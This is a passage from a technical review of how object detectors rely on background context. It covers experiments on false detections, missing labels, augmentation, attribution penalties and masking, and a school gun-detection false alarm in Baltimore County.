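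They tried two remedies. One is a filter that compares each detection's features with those of known objects and rejects detections too far from their nearest neighbours. The other is fine-tuning, a short period of further training, for which they added about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the targets but belong to other classes. They labelled everything in these photographs as background. The table gives the number of false detections.

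| Training data and test set | Original | With filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Pascal VOC, far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD-100K, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD-100K, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

Resemblance clearly mattered for the Pascal VOC detector, which made more than twice as many false detections in the near set as in the far set. The driving detector made almost as many in the far set as in the near set. It was trained only on driving scenes, so even an ordinary photograph of a household object may have been unlike any background in its training data.

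Fine-tuning alone reduced the driving detector's false detections by 84%, and adding the filter raised the reduction to 91%. The detector's mAP on driving scenes fell by about one point, and its results for small and heavily hidden targets hardly changed. The numbers may be slightly optimistic, because He and colleagues appear to have chosen which stage of the fine-tuning to report after seeing results on the same test sets. The bias is probably small, since the number of false detections fell sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and stabilised within a few more.

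The extra photographs showed objects chosen for their resemblance to targets, yet false detections fell slightly more in the far set than in the near set (70% against 66% for Pascal VOC, and 87% against 81% for BDD-100K). The detectors therefore seem to have learned something broader than a list of look-alikes. The driving detector, for example, may tend to reject anything in a photograph that doesn't look like a street. This would reduce false detections in both test sets but would be less useful on the road, where an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar scene.

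The test sets may also contain some real targets. He and colleagues screened the photographs for targets with another detector, then with an optional human check. If YOLOv10 correctly detected a target that this screening had missed, the detection would count as false.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a system from Omnilert that searches security camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it falsely flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School who had been holding a packet of crisps, which led police to draw their guns on the student.

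According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station, and police arrived at 7:23. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation. The false detection was the detector's error, but the police response also required a failure of communication among staff after the alert was correctly cancelled.

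The public explanations of the detection differ. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* quotes an Omnilert spokesperson who blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way the student held it. ABC 17 News reports that the student told a local television station he had been holding the packet with two hands and one finger out. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded, in a report quoted by The Baltimore Banner, that the perceived threat was "based on the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and not the packet itself. Investigators described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket.

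The Banner's account mentions no attribution map and no test with an edited image, so these explanations don't establish which pixels produced the detection. If the packet looked like a gun, the detector failed to reject a look-alike. If the hand mattered more, the detector may have learned that a certain grip usually accompanies a gun, much as YOLOv6 used dogs as evidence for frisbees in the study by Dreyer and colleagues. Running the detector on the same image with the packet edited out, and again with a phone in its place, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

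False alarms were not unusual for this system. The Banner reports that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Such a low share is expected when guns are rare and the system checks many images. According to the inspector general, it searches images from 9,500 cameras. If each camera supplied one image a minute for ten hours a day, the system would check 5.7 million images a day, and one false alarm per million images would still produce about six false alarms a day.

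### Targets that the labels leave out

An object detector can also learn to reject the objects it is supposed to find. For example, if annotators overlooked a sign in a training photograph, a candidate box on that sign counts as background, so the detector is trained to reject it.

If the detector gives this sign a score of 0.9, the gradient of cross-entropy at the classifier's output has size 0.9 and pushes the score down. For a labelled sign with the same score, the gradient has size 0.1 and pushes the score up. One unlabelled sign therefore cancels the effect of nine labelled ones. If a fraction $m$ of similar signs has no label, the average loss on them is

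$$L = -(1-m)\log p - m\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the score for "sign". The loss is lowest at $p = 1-m$. With 10% of the labels missing, the ideal score is 0.9, which is where the nine upward pushes and the single downward push balance.

Methods that emphasise difficult background make missing labels more harmful. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ and no class weight gives the unlabelled sign, scored at 0.9, a loss of $0.9^2 \times 2.30$, or 1.87. This is about 19 times the combined loss of 100,000 easy background boxes. If 20% of the labels are missing, the score that minimises the expected loss is about 0.63 under focal loss, compared with 0.80 under cross-entropy. Online hard example mining has a similar weakness because it selects boxes with high loss, which include unlabelled signs with high scores.

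Saha and colleagues explain that YOLO's training pushes the objectness score towards zero at background locations and trains the class probabilities only where there is a labelled object. An unlabelled sign therefore lowers objectness but doesn't teach the network that the sign belongs to another class. YOLO multiplies the two scores, so a sign with an objectness of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.95 scores only 0.19 and would probably not appear in the output.

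Labels missing at random need not cause many misses. With cross-entropy and a threshold of 0.3, more than 70% of the labels would have to be missing before the ideal score fell below the threshold. Systematic omissions are more harmful. If annotators skipped 80% of the distant signs but none of the nearby ones, the network could learn the difference and give distant signs a score of 0.2, which is below the threshold. A test set from the same annotators might not reveal these misses, since most of the distant signs would be unlabeled there too.

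Combining datasets can cause the same problem on a large scale. Suppose a developer adds TT100K, which leaves motorway direction boards unlabelled, to the Mapillary data without filling in the missing labels. If half the boards come from each dataset, a detector that looks only at the boards can do no better than to score them all 0.5. A detector that also uses the surrounding street can recognise which dataset a photograph comes from, and reach a much lower loss by reporting boards in Mapillary photographs and rejecting them in TT100K ones. A detector trained with missing labels could therefore learn to depend on the scene as well as to overlook targets.

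The fine-tuning by He and colleagues, which deliberately labels objects as background, suggests how strongly unlabelled objects can affect training. About 2,000 photographs were enough to remove most of the false detections. Accidentally omitted labels should have a weaker effect, since labelled examples of the same class still train the detector to find it. A researcher could measure this effect directly by deleting a known fraction of the labels from a well-annotated dataset, retraining the detector and testing it on complete labels.

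Missing labels also distort the measurement of errors. Bolya et al. found that many of the confident "background errors" on COCO were real objects. In an older benchmark for unfamiliar objects, He et al. found the same problem. Its 1,852 photographs were supposed to contain no targets, but another detector found 220 targets in 104 of them. These accounted for about 13% of the detections the benchmark counted as false. Removing the affected photographs lowered the rate at which a filter wrongly accepted unfamiliar objects by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD-100K.

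### Telling unknown objects from background

An ordinary detector can only report a camel on the road as one of its target classes or report nothing. Open-world detectors add a third option, "unknown object". This option is hard to learn because the training data contains no boxes with this label, and any unknown objects in the photographs count as background.

A common approach takes the candidate boxes with the highest objectness among those that match no label, and trains the detector to classify them as "unknown" instead of "background". In the street photograph, this might correctly select the pharmacy cross. But the detector learns objectness from the same incomplete labels, so the method works best for unknown objects that resemble labelled ones. It can also select a shop window or half of a building, and it labels an overlooked speed-limit sign "unknown", which is still wrong.

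Other methods check the detector's output afterwards. A filter like the one He and colleagues used can change a reported "car" to "unknown". The usual procedure sets the filter's threshold so that 95% of detections on ordinary test photographs pass. Unusual targets raise this threshold. When He and colleagues removed visually atypical objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, the nearest-neighbour filter wrongly accepted 45% of unfamiliar objects in the older benchmark, down from 54%. The 45% figure is a poor guide to actual use, where the filter must distinguish unusual birds from objects that are not birds.

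*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* argues that detectors are typically too confident for their predictions to reveal unfamiliar objects. It adds an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, and looks for inconsistencies between the generator's output and the class the detector reported. The two models are trained on different objectives, so they may not make the same mistakes.

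Both checks start from a box that the detector has already reported, so neither can recover an unknown object that the detector rejected as background. Fine-tuning the detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background may produce more of these rejections. That is fine if the detector only has to count cars, but if it also has to warn a driver about obstacles, the driver gets no warning about the camel instead of a warning with the wrong label.

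## Training methods that reduce dependence on the background

Fine-tuning on photographs of look-alikes, as He and colleagues did, teaches a detector to reject more background regions, but it doesn't stop a bus from changing the score of a real sign. Developers can weaken that influence by changing the training images so that buses no longer predict signs, adding a penalty to the loss for relying on evidence from outside the box, or building a network that discards background features.

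### Changing the training images

A developer can break the link between signs and streets by cutting signs out of photographs and pasting them into other scenes. The boxes move with the signs, so nobody has to draw new ones. But the method requires the signs' outlines and scenes that contain no unlabelled signs.

The two-cue classifier gives an idea of how many pasted images this takes. Suppose the presence of a bus matches the label in 90% of ordinary regions, but only 50% of the time in pasted images.

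| Share of pasted images in training | Agreement of the bus with the label | Ideal weight of the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 8.5% | 86.6% | 1.87 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

A small share of pasted images should therefore leave most of the dependence in place. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested a share this small by retraining YOLO26 on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, with and without about 11,000 manipulated images (roughly 9% extra). Each set of manipulated images used only one kind of manipulation. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 on 990 ordinary photographs kept out of training. The last column is the AP in new scenes divided by the AP on the original photographs.

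| Added images | AP | Misses | Reported boxes | Relative AP in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | | | 0.346 |
| Objects in new scenes | 0.899 | −17.7% | +36.1% | 0.385 |
| Objects on noise | 0.904 | −22.0% | +23.0% | 0.355 |
| Shrunken objects | 0.903 | −21.1% | +22.3% | 0.356 |
| Enlarged objects | 0.888 | −8.9% | +26.1% | 0.356 |
| Rotated objects | 0.899 | −17.7% | +29.2% | 0.348 |
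| Moved objects | 0.900 | −18.7% | +23.3% | 0.352 |

All the retrained versions did better on ordinary photographs, but this does not show that they depend less on the background. Adding rotated objects raised AP on those photographs exactly as much as adding objects in new scenes, yet made almost no difference when the scene changed (0.348 against 0.346). Only training on new scenes helped noticeably when the scene changed, and even that detector lost more than 60% of its AP. These losses are far larger than in the benchmark's main test, where YOLO26 kept 93% of its AP, so the two tests are not comparable, but the comparison between the retrained versions should still hold.

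The effect on false positives is unclear. Zlotnikov and colleagues report no count of them for the retrained detectors, and the AP figures may not reveal an increase. For every version, AP and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1, which would be a strange coincidence if AP were a true average precision. The sum would always be 1 if the evaluation followed a single object in each photograph and "AP" were the fraction of those objects found, which false positives do not affect.

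When new scenes were added to training, the number of boxes rose by 36.1% and misses fell by 17.7%, so false positives probably increased too. If misses fell by the same proportion across all labelled objects, the recovered objects can account for all the new boxes only if the original detector missed at least two objects for every box it reported. Otherwise, some of the new boxes must be duplicates, false alarms or real objects without labels. Part of the reduction in misses may have come from higher scores overall, which have the same effect as a lower threshold. To rule this out, one could set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false positives per photograph and then compare their misses.

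The gains are also small in absolute terms. If the evaluation followed one object per photograph, the smallest gain, 1.1 points, amounts to 11 objects out of 990. The researchers appear to have trained each version once and compared them all with the same baseline, so a baseline run that scored low by chance would have inflated every gain.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training on new scenes raised the average relative AP on the other kinds of manipulation by 11.3 points. However, the baseline's average includes the new-scene test, by far the hardest, while the retrained detector's average leaves it out. Over the same four tests, the average rises from 0.872 to 0.880, less than one point. Each training run took 18 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so the method takes little compute to try.

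### Does the pasted object have to fit the scene?

Two results on pasting objects into training images seem to conflict. *Modeling Visual Context Is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018) found that pasted objects help when the context fits and that mismatched backgrounds reduce accuracy. *Simple Copy-Paste Is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) found that pasting objects at random improved accuracy.

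Both can be right, because pasting has two effects. It gives the network more examples of each object, which should help in any setting. Random pasting also weakens the link between the object and its usual scene, which lowers accuracy on test photographs where that link holds. In the two-cue example, pasting objects into half of the training images raises the average loss on ordinary photographs from 0.119 to 0.149. Where buses are unrelated to signs, it lowers the loss from 0.344 to 0.216. Random pasting therefore improves accuracy on an ordinary benchmark only if the benefit of the extra examples outweighs the loss of context. Pasting into fitting scenes provides the examples and keeps the context, but it doesn't make the detector any less dependent on the scene.

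The result may also depend on how much real data there is, what share of the images is pasted, and how unusual the random scenes are. A kitchen object, for example, isn't badly out of place in another indoor photograph. If the network can recognise pasted objects by their visible seams, it can learn to ignore the scene only for those objects and keep relying on it in real photographs. An experiment that varied how well the scene suits the object, while keeping the number of pasted objects and the blending fixed, would separate these explanations.

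### Penalising evidence from outside the box

Another approach leaves the images alone and adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{loc}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much of the attribution map lies in the wrong place, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues introduced an early version under the name "right for the right reasons". In the general form given by Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, it is

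$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})\,\hat{A}_{ij}^2$$

where $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the normalised attribution at position $(i,j)$ and $M_{ij}$ is 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside it. Attribution on the sign costs nothing, while attribution on the bus adds to the loss. At each step the training program computes an attribution map, usually from gradients, and then computes how changing the network's weights would change that map.

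Rao and colleagues compared this penalty with three others on image classifiers trained on Pascal VOC and COCO. Their own proposal, the Energy loss, is the negative of the attribution share, so lowering the loss raises the share. It gave the best combinations of classification accuracy and attribution share. The $L_1$ loss pushes attribution to fill the whole box evenly, including the background in its corners. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, results with the $L_1$ loss became much worse, while results with the Energy loss hardly changed.

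Using the background can lower the classification loss while raising the penalty. In the earlier example, using the road raises a blurred sign's score from 0.6 to 0.9, which lowers the cross-entropy by 0.41. If it also lowers the attribution share from 1.0 to 0.6, the Energy loss rises by 0.4, so ignoring the road gives the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1. For a clear sign whose score rises from 0.95 to 0.99 with the road, the cross-entropy falls by only 0.04, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.1 is enough to cancel this if the Energy loss rises by the same 0.4. A moderate penalty could therefore stop the network from using context except for objects that are hard to recognize without it, provided that the network can treat the two cases differently.

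With boxes for only 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, Rao and colleagues raised the attribution share by up to 23.0 points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Further increases in the share generally lowered F1 more. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs, so a classifier that stops using context loses useful evidence. The penalty also slows training, although computing the attribution map at a middle layer instead of at the input made training 1.7 times faster with similar gains.

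A better test of the method uses images with misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every waterbird in the training images appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land, but the test images mix them. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the classifier had to name the background and the penalty applied to the bird. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background then rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Since accuracy improved on both tasks, the penalty must have changed which evidence the classifier used as well as its maps. But the 56.1% accuracy on waterbirds in front of land is little better than guessing between two classes, so much of the dependence on the background remained.

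### A loss that turns context against itself

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, change the cross-entropy itself. For the network they consider, the correct class's lead over another class $k$ is a sum of contributions $C_{k,ij}$ from the cells of the last feature map. Ordinary cross-entropy adds up the contributions from object and context in the same way, but their version treats the two differently:

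$$\ell = \log \sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{object}} C_{k,ij} + \sum_{\text{context}} |C_{k,ij}|\Big)$$

For example, suppose there are two classes and the sign's cells add 2 to the correct class's lead. If a bus cell adds another 1, ordinary cross-entropy falls from 0.127 to 0.049, but the new loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. The new loss would rise by the same amount if the bus cell contributed −1, and it is lowest when the bus cell contributes nothing. The method needs a rough outline of the object during training, which an existing segmentation model can supply, but it needs no outline after training. Setpal and Liu report consistent gains on several sets of images in which the context changes.

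The loss restricts where the evidence lies on the last feature map, but not which pixels it came from. Because receptive fields are large, the network could satisfy the loss by encoding information about the bus in the cells that cover the sign. The map would then show evidence only on the sign, but replacing the bus would still change the score.

Other penalties also have weaknesses. *CAMAL* (2026) rewards Grad-CAM attribution inside an object's outline and penalises it elsewhere. Because Grad-CAM can highlight regions that don't affect the score, this penalty may partly correct errors in the map instead of errors in the network. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), on medical images, keeps only attribution values of at least half the maximum and penalises the share of these that falls outside the bounding box. The attribution doesn't have to fill the box, because a rectangle around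 a lesion also contains healthy tissue. But the threshold also exempts faint attribution from the penalty, however large an area it covers.

### Better maps without better behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how often attribution penalties improve the attribution map more than the network's behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave the classifier one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then compared the penalties with also training the classifier on copies that showed only the object. In the test images, the shortcuts were unrelated to the class.

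| Change in training | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on attribution share |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that show only the object | 4.8 points | Modest gains |
| Attribution penalties | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points |

The penalties improved the maps far more than they improved accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the object alone and on the shortcut alone. Training on object-only copies most reliably increased the classifiers' reliance on the object, especially with the corner square and with backgrounds that nearly always matched the class. It helped much less with the colour cast, because a cut-out object keeps its tint. The reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic for every method, since the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test images they used to measure the gains. Several of these gains came with lower accuracy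 on images where the shortcut still held.

Someone who compared only attribution shares here would have chosen the less effective method. Dembinsky and colleagues note that most earlier work mainly checks whether attribution maps agree with human annotations. Another recent paper states its warning in the title, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). A few chosen heatmaps are even weaker evidence, because they don't even show the average effect on the maps.

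All these penalties, from 2023 to 2026, were developed and tested on classifiers, and applying them to detectors raises new problems. Each detected object needs its own attribution map, so a photograph with seven signs needs seven maps per training step, unless the program samples one sign at a time, as Rao and colleagues sampled one class per image. The choice of layer is probably more important. A detector calculates a box's score mainly from the cells at that box, so on the last feature map nearly all the attribution already lies inside the box. A penalty there would have little to correct, even if those cells contained a lot of information about the road. The penalty would have to apply to the input pixels or an early layer, which takes more computation.

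A direct alternative that needs no attribution map is to penalize the difference between a detector's scores for the same sign in two scenes, which the usual detection losses do not do. This penalty would have to be combined with the normal loss, because a detector that scores every sign at zero also shows no difference between scenes.

### Masking background features

Some networks have a component that turns down parts of the feature map. A spatial attention module is a small branch that computes a number between 0 and 1 for every cell and multiplies the cell's features by it:

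$$F'_{ij} = m_{ij}\,F_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \sigma\big(g(F)_{ij}\big)$$

$F_{ij}$ is the cell's feature vector, $g$ is the branch, and $\sigma$ maps the branch's output to between 0 and 1. If the module gives the bus 0.1 and the sign 0.9, later layers receive the bus's features at a tenth of their strength. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these numbers don't have to add up to one, so the module can scale down the whole image when there is no sign in it.

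Such modules are popular in remote sensing, the analysis of images taken from aircraft and satellites. A vehicle in these images may cover fewer than ten pixels, shadows hide some vehicles, and parts of the ground look like vehicles. *Remote Sensing Object Detection Meets Deep Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 300 papers, lists two remedies for objects that produce only a weak response in the network, which are suppressing background noise and making more use of context.

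A module that suppresses the bus's features doesn't necessarily make the sign's score independent of the bus. The sign's cells may already contain information about the bus from earlier layers. The bus can also affect the factor the module applies to the sign, because the branch $g$ has its own receptive field. If the sign's cell gets a factor of 0.9 with a bus nearby and 0.5 without one, removing the bus weakens the sign's features by 44%. Yet with the bus present, the module's map would show a bright sign and a dark bus, which looks like successful suppression.

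Selective computation goes further by skipping the background in later layers. In *Selective Convolutional Network*, Ling, Qin and colleagues (2020) added a branch to SSD, an early one-stage detector, that uses shallow features to predict a mask of locations that may contain an object. Later layers compute features only at those locations. Elsewhere, the features are set to zero and the detector reports no boxes. To train the branch, the researchers marked as foreground the inside of every labelled box and a narrow margin around it, to keep some context and allow for errors in the mask. The table gives results for SSD and for Pelee, a smaller detector.

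| Detector and dataset | Computation saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD on VOC, later mask | 19.1% | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| SSD on VOC, earlier mask | 31.3% | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Pelee on VOC | 33.1% | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| SSD on COCO | 22.9% | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| Pelee on COCO | 31.9% | 22.6 | 20.7 |

The VOC figures are mAP, and the COCO figures are AP averaged over IoU thresholds. Ling and colleagues doubled the number of training steps so that the network could also learn the masks.

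This design should limit the influence of distant objects more than an attention module does. By the receptive-field formula, a cell at the later mask position receives information from an area only 44 pixels wide in a 300-by-300-pixel image. If the mask removes a bus on the other side of the image, the bus can no longer affect the sign's features through the main network. It can still affect the mask, because the branch uses layers that combine information from the whole image. If the branch mistakenly marks a distant sign as background, no later layer can recover it.

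Ling and colleagues measured accuracy and computation on ordinary photographs, so they didn't test their claim that a well-designed detector should find a bicycle just as well after someone erases the street around it. LaSt-ViT's detection benchmarks don't alter the backgrounds either. The small drop in accuracy on VOC suggests that SSD can learn to detect objects without detailed features from most of the background. It doesn't show how strongly the original SSD relied on those features, or whether the new one would work better in an unfamiliar scene.

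### The cost of losing useful context

Methods that reduce dependence on the background can remove evidence that the detector needs, whether they change the images, the loss or the network. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality image. It is hard to identify by itself, but on a desk, in front of a monitor and next to a mouse, it is almost certainly a keyboard. They add that detecting very small objects may require information from a much wider area, because the pixels next to these objects are often as uninformative as the pixels within them.

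Measurements suggest that detectors rely on the background more for small objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the background with soft noise, the share of objects with a candidate box fell by 8.4% overall but by 22.0% for small objects. With plain colours, it fell by 2.8% and 9.1%. The masked detectors' larger losses on COCO are consistent with this, since COCO has more small objects than VOC, but those losses could also arise because masks are most likely to cut out small objects by mistake.

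In tests by Kayhan and van Gemert, detectors were most accurate with about 100 pixels visible on each side of the object. A method that keeps this margin and removes only the more distant scene might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would leave the detector dependent on whatever usually stands right next to the object, such as the pole under a sign.

In the two-cue classifier, removing the bus's influence changes no decisions about clear signs, but it lowers accuracy on blurred signs from 90% to 60% wherever the training correlation holds. It raises accuracy only where the bus cue matches the label less than 60% of the time.

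## What background influence implies for reliability

Developers often use attribution maps to judge whether a network is reliable. They trust the network if its map for a traffic sign is bright on the sign, and suspect a spurious correlation if the map is bright on the trees behind it. According to *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025), nobody had systematically tested this inference.

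A network can give a wrong answer even when its map is bright on the target. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) shows maps for a hand-sign classifier when it named the wrong sign. The maps still highlighted the hand, because the classifier had confused signs with nearly the same finger positions. It is harder to test whether a bright background indicates a fault, because the test requires networks that differ only in what their training backgrounds could teach them.

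### The same traffic signs with two kinds of background

Sielemann and colleagues used computer graphics to render 82 classes of German traffic signs. In their correlated datasets, each sign stands where German traffic regulations make it most likely, so a wildlife warning appears in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the program picks the surroundings at random. Each version has three levels of camera variation, from strictly frontal to strongly tilted views, making six datasets, each with 41,000 training and 49,200 test images. The researchers trained three classifiers on each dataset: ResNet-50 and two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt.

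The attribution share was calculated with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which, much like LIME, hides random combinations of patches and fits a contribution for each patch. The table gives the shares for networks trained on frontal views, all measured on the same correlated test images.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated training | Kernel SHAP, correlated training | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated training | Grad-CAM, correlated training |
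|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Correlated training lowered the share in five of the six comparisons, usually by very little. For ConvNeXt-Small, the two methods show changes in opposite directions. The choice of network affected the share more than the training data did. A developer who used Kernel SHAP and accepted only shares above 0.7 would pass both ResNets and reject all four ConvNeXts, whichever backgrounds they had trained on.

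The rejected networks were no less accurate. ConvNeXt-Small with correlated training had a share of 0.633 and classified 99.80% of the uncorrelated frontal images correctly. ResNet-50 with uncorrelated training had a share of 0.742 and classified 99.77% correctly.

Correlated training did affect accuracy in the way one would expect. It beat uncorrelated training every time the test backgrounds were also correlated. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the worst result came from training on correlated backgrounds and testing on uncorrelated ones. But the effects were tiny, at most about 0.1 percentage points for the same network and camera level. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, the accuracies correspond to roughly these numbers of errors in 49,200 images:

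| Training backgrounds | Errors, correlated test | Errors, uncorrelated test |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 59 | 84 |
| Correlated | 54 | 98 |

The network trained on correlated signs and backgrounds made 44 more errors when the backgrounds no longer matched the signs. The network trained without that correlation still made 25 more, so only about 20 of the 44 extra errors seem to come from reliance on the usual surroundings. Correlated training prevented about five errors where the correlation held.

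Sielemann and colleagues report that training on correlated data gives a statistically significant advantage on correlated test data (p = 0.0001). They count the best and last epochs of each training run as separate observations, which overstates the amount of evidence. But the advantage appeared in every comparison, so it is probably real.

The renderer also lights each sign from its surroundings, and 19% of the town scenes were at night, compared with 6% of the countryside scenes. A network could therefore have learned part of the correlation from the lighting on the sign itself, which the attribution share counts as evidence from the target.

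Changing the task affected the share more than changing the backgrounds did. Sielemann and colleagues compared networks on signs of a single shape, and those trained only on that shape had shares 0.03 to 0.08 higher than those trained on all 82 classes. Their explanation is that a network needs the outline to tell a triangle from a circle, and can find the outline only by comparing the pixels on both sides of the edge. If every sign is a triangle, the outline doesn't help tell the classes apart. This explanation is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to learn and less than a third of the training images.

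All of these networks are classifiers with almost perfect scores, so the background could do little to help or harm their accuracy. A detector must also locate the sign, which is often only a few pixels wide, and the same correlation could matter far more for that task. The experiment still refutes the general inference, because it shows that background attribution can increase for reasons unrelated to poor training.

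### When the influence does harm

Background influence makes a detector unreliable when three conditions hold together:

- The prediction changes when the background changes. A bright map is not enough, since it can be an artefact or show information about the object that the network has stored in background tokens.
- The association between background and target fails somewhere the detector will be used.
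- The evidence from the object itself is too weak to outweigh the missing or misleading context.

In the earlier street example, seeing a road added only 0.21 to the log-odds of a sign, while not seeing one subtracted 3.0. A clear sign that scores 0.95 on its own pixels would drop to 0.49 in a warehouse, which is still above a threshold of 0.3. A blurred sign that scores 0.60 on its own pixels would rise to 0.65 on a road, but in a warehouse it would drop to 0.07 and the detector would miss it.

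*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a case in which the losses are large. The task is to name the vehicle in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, a picture of the ground built from radar echoes. ATRNet-STAR, a recent benchmark for this task, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Shaya trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small on whole images, on images with a square over the vehicle set to zero, and on the square alone. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the new test scenes were a factory, a town and woodland.

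| Input in training and testing | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, a network could identify the vehicle from the background alone three times out of four. That figure may be inflated, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates and some may be in both the training and validation data. In new scenes, the network trained without backgrounds scored 8 points higher than the one trained with them, so access to the background had made the second network worse at recognising vehicles in unfamiliar places.

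The vehicle-only network also lost 64 points when the scene changed, so background accounts for only part of the collapse. Some of that loss may still come from background, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, which made about two thirds of the "vehicle" input ground. But other differences between the recordings probably matter too, and a network might still fail in new places even if a developer removed all background influence.

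### Context as legitimate evidence

Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background attribution is not harmful in itself, and that whether it is desirable depends on what the network is for. Regulations throughout Germany place wildlife warning signs beside rural roads, so a network used only on German roads can rely on this association and will make fewer mistakes if it does. On this view, a developer who trains the association away discards valid evidence for the sake of a better-looking heatmap.

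The argument holds when the cause of the association will still operate where the detector is used, but fails when the association comes from how the data were collected. *Automated Detection and Encoding of Cartographic Signs in Historical Maps* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A simple classifier given only the background colour around each map symbol still learned something about which of 24 classes the symbol belonged to. Paper colour and scanner settings have nothing to do with what a symbol means, and they will differ in the next archive. The test also assigned symbols to training or validation at random, so symbols from the same sheet could appear in both, and paper colour helps most in that case.

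Even when there is a good reason for an object to appear against a particular background, there are exceptions, and these may matter most. Roadworks put signs in places where drivers don't expect them. A detector that gives such a sign a low score because of its surroundings fails when the driver most needs the warning. Even if relying on background lowers the average error, whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm the rare misses cause.

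A system can also count context twice. Suppose a car's software combines the detector's score with a map of where signs are likely to be. If the score already reflects the fact that the car is on a country road, the software counts that evidence again and its combined estimate is overconfident. A detector that used only the sign's pixels would be easier to combine with other sources, even if it were slightly less accurate by itself.

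A detector that relies on the background may work for years with a fixed camera, such as one at a factory gate, as long as nobody moves the camera. In a car, this reliance is a problem from the start because the background changes as the car moves.

### How an overall score hides the problem

Suppose 95% of test images show familiar scenes, in which a detector misses 10% of signs, and 5% show unfamiliar ones, in which it misses 25%. If the signs are divided in the same proportions, the overall miss rate is

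$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 25\% = 10.75\%$$

The rate in unfamiliar scenes is two and a half times as high, but it raises the total by less than one point. A second detector that depends less on the scene could have almost the same total:

| Detector | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes | Overall, 5% unfamiliar | Overall, 50% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the scene heavily | 10% | 25% | 10.75% | 17.5% |
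| Uses the scene less | 10.5% | 15% | 10.73% | 12.75% |

The two detectors would be indistinguishable on the original test set, but at a new site where half the scenes are unfamiliar, the first would miss over a third more signs than the second.

Shaya found something similar in radar images. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored almost the same as ConvNeXt on whole images in two standard benchmarks. When Shaya removed the vehicles and retrained both networks, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate. This shows that SARATR-X can extract more from the background, a difference that can't be seen in the standard scores. It doesn't directly show that SARATR-X does so when the vehicle is visible.

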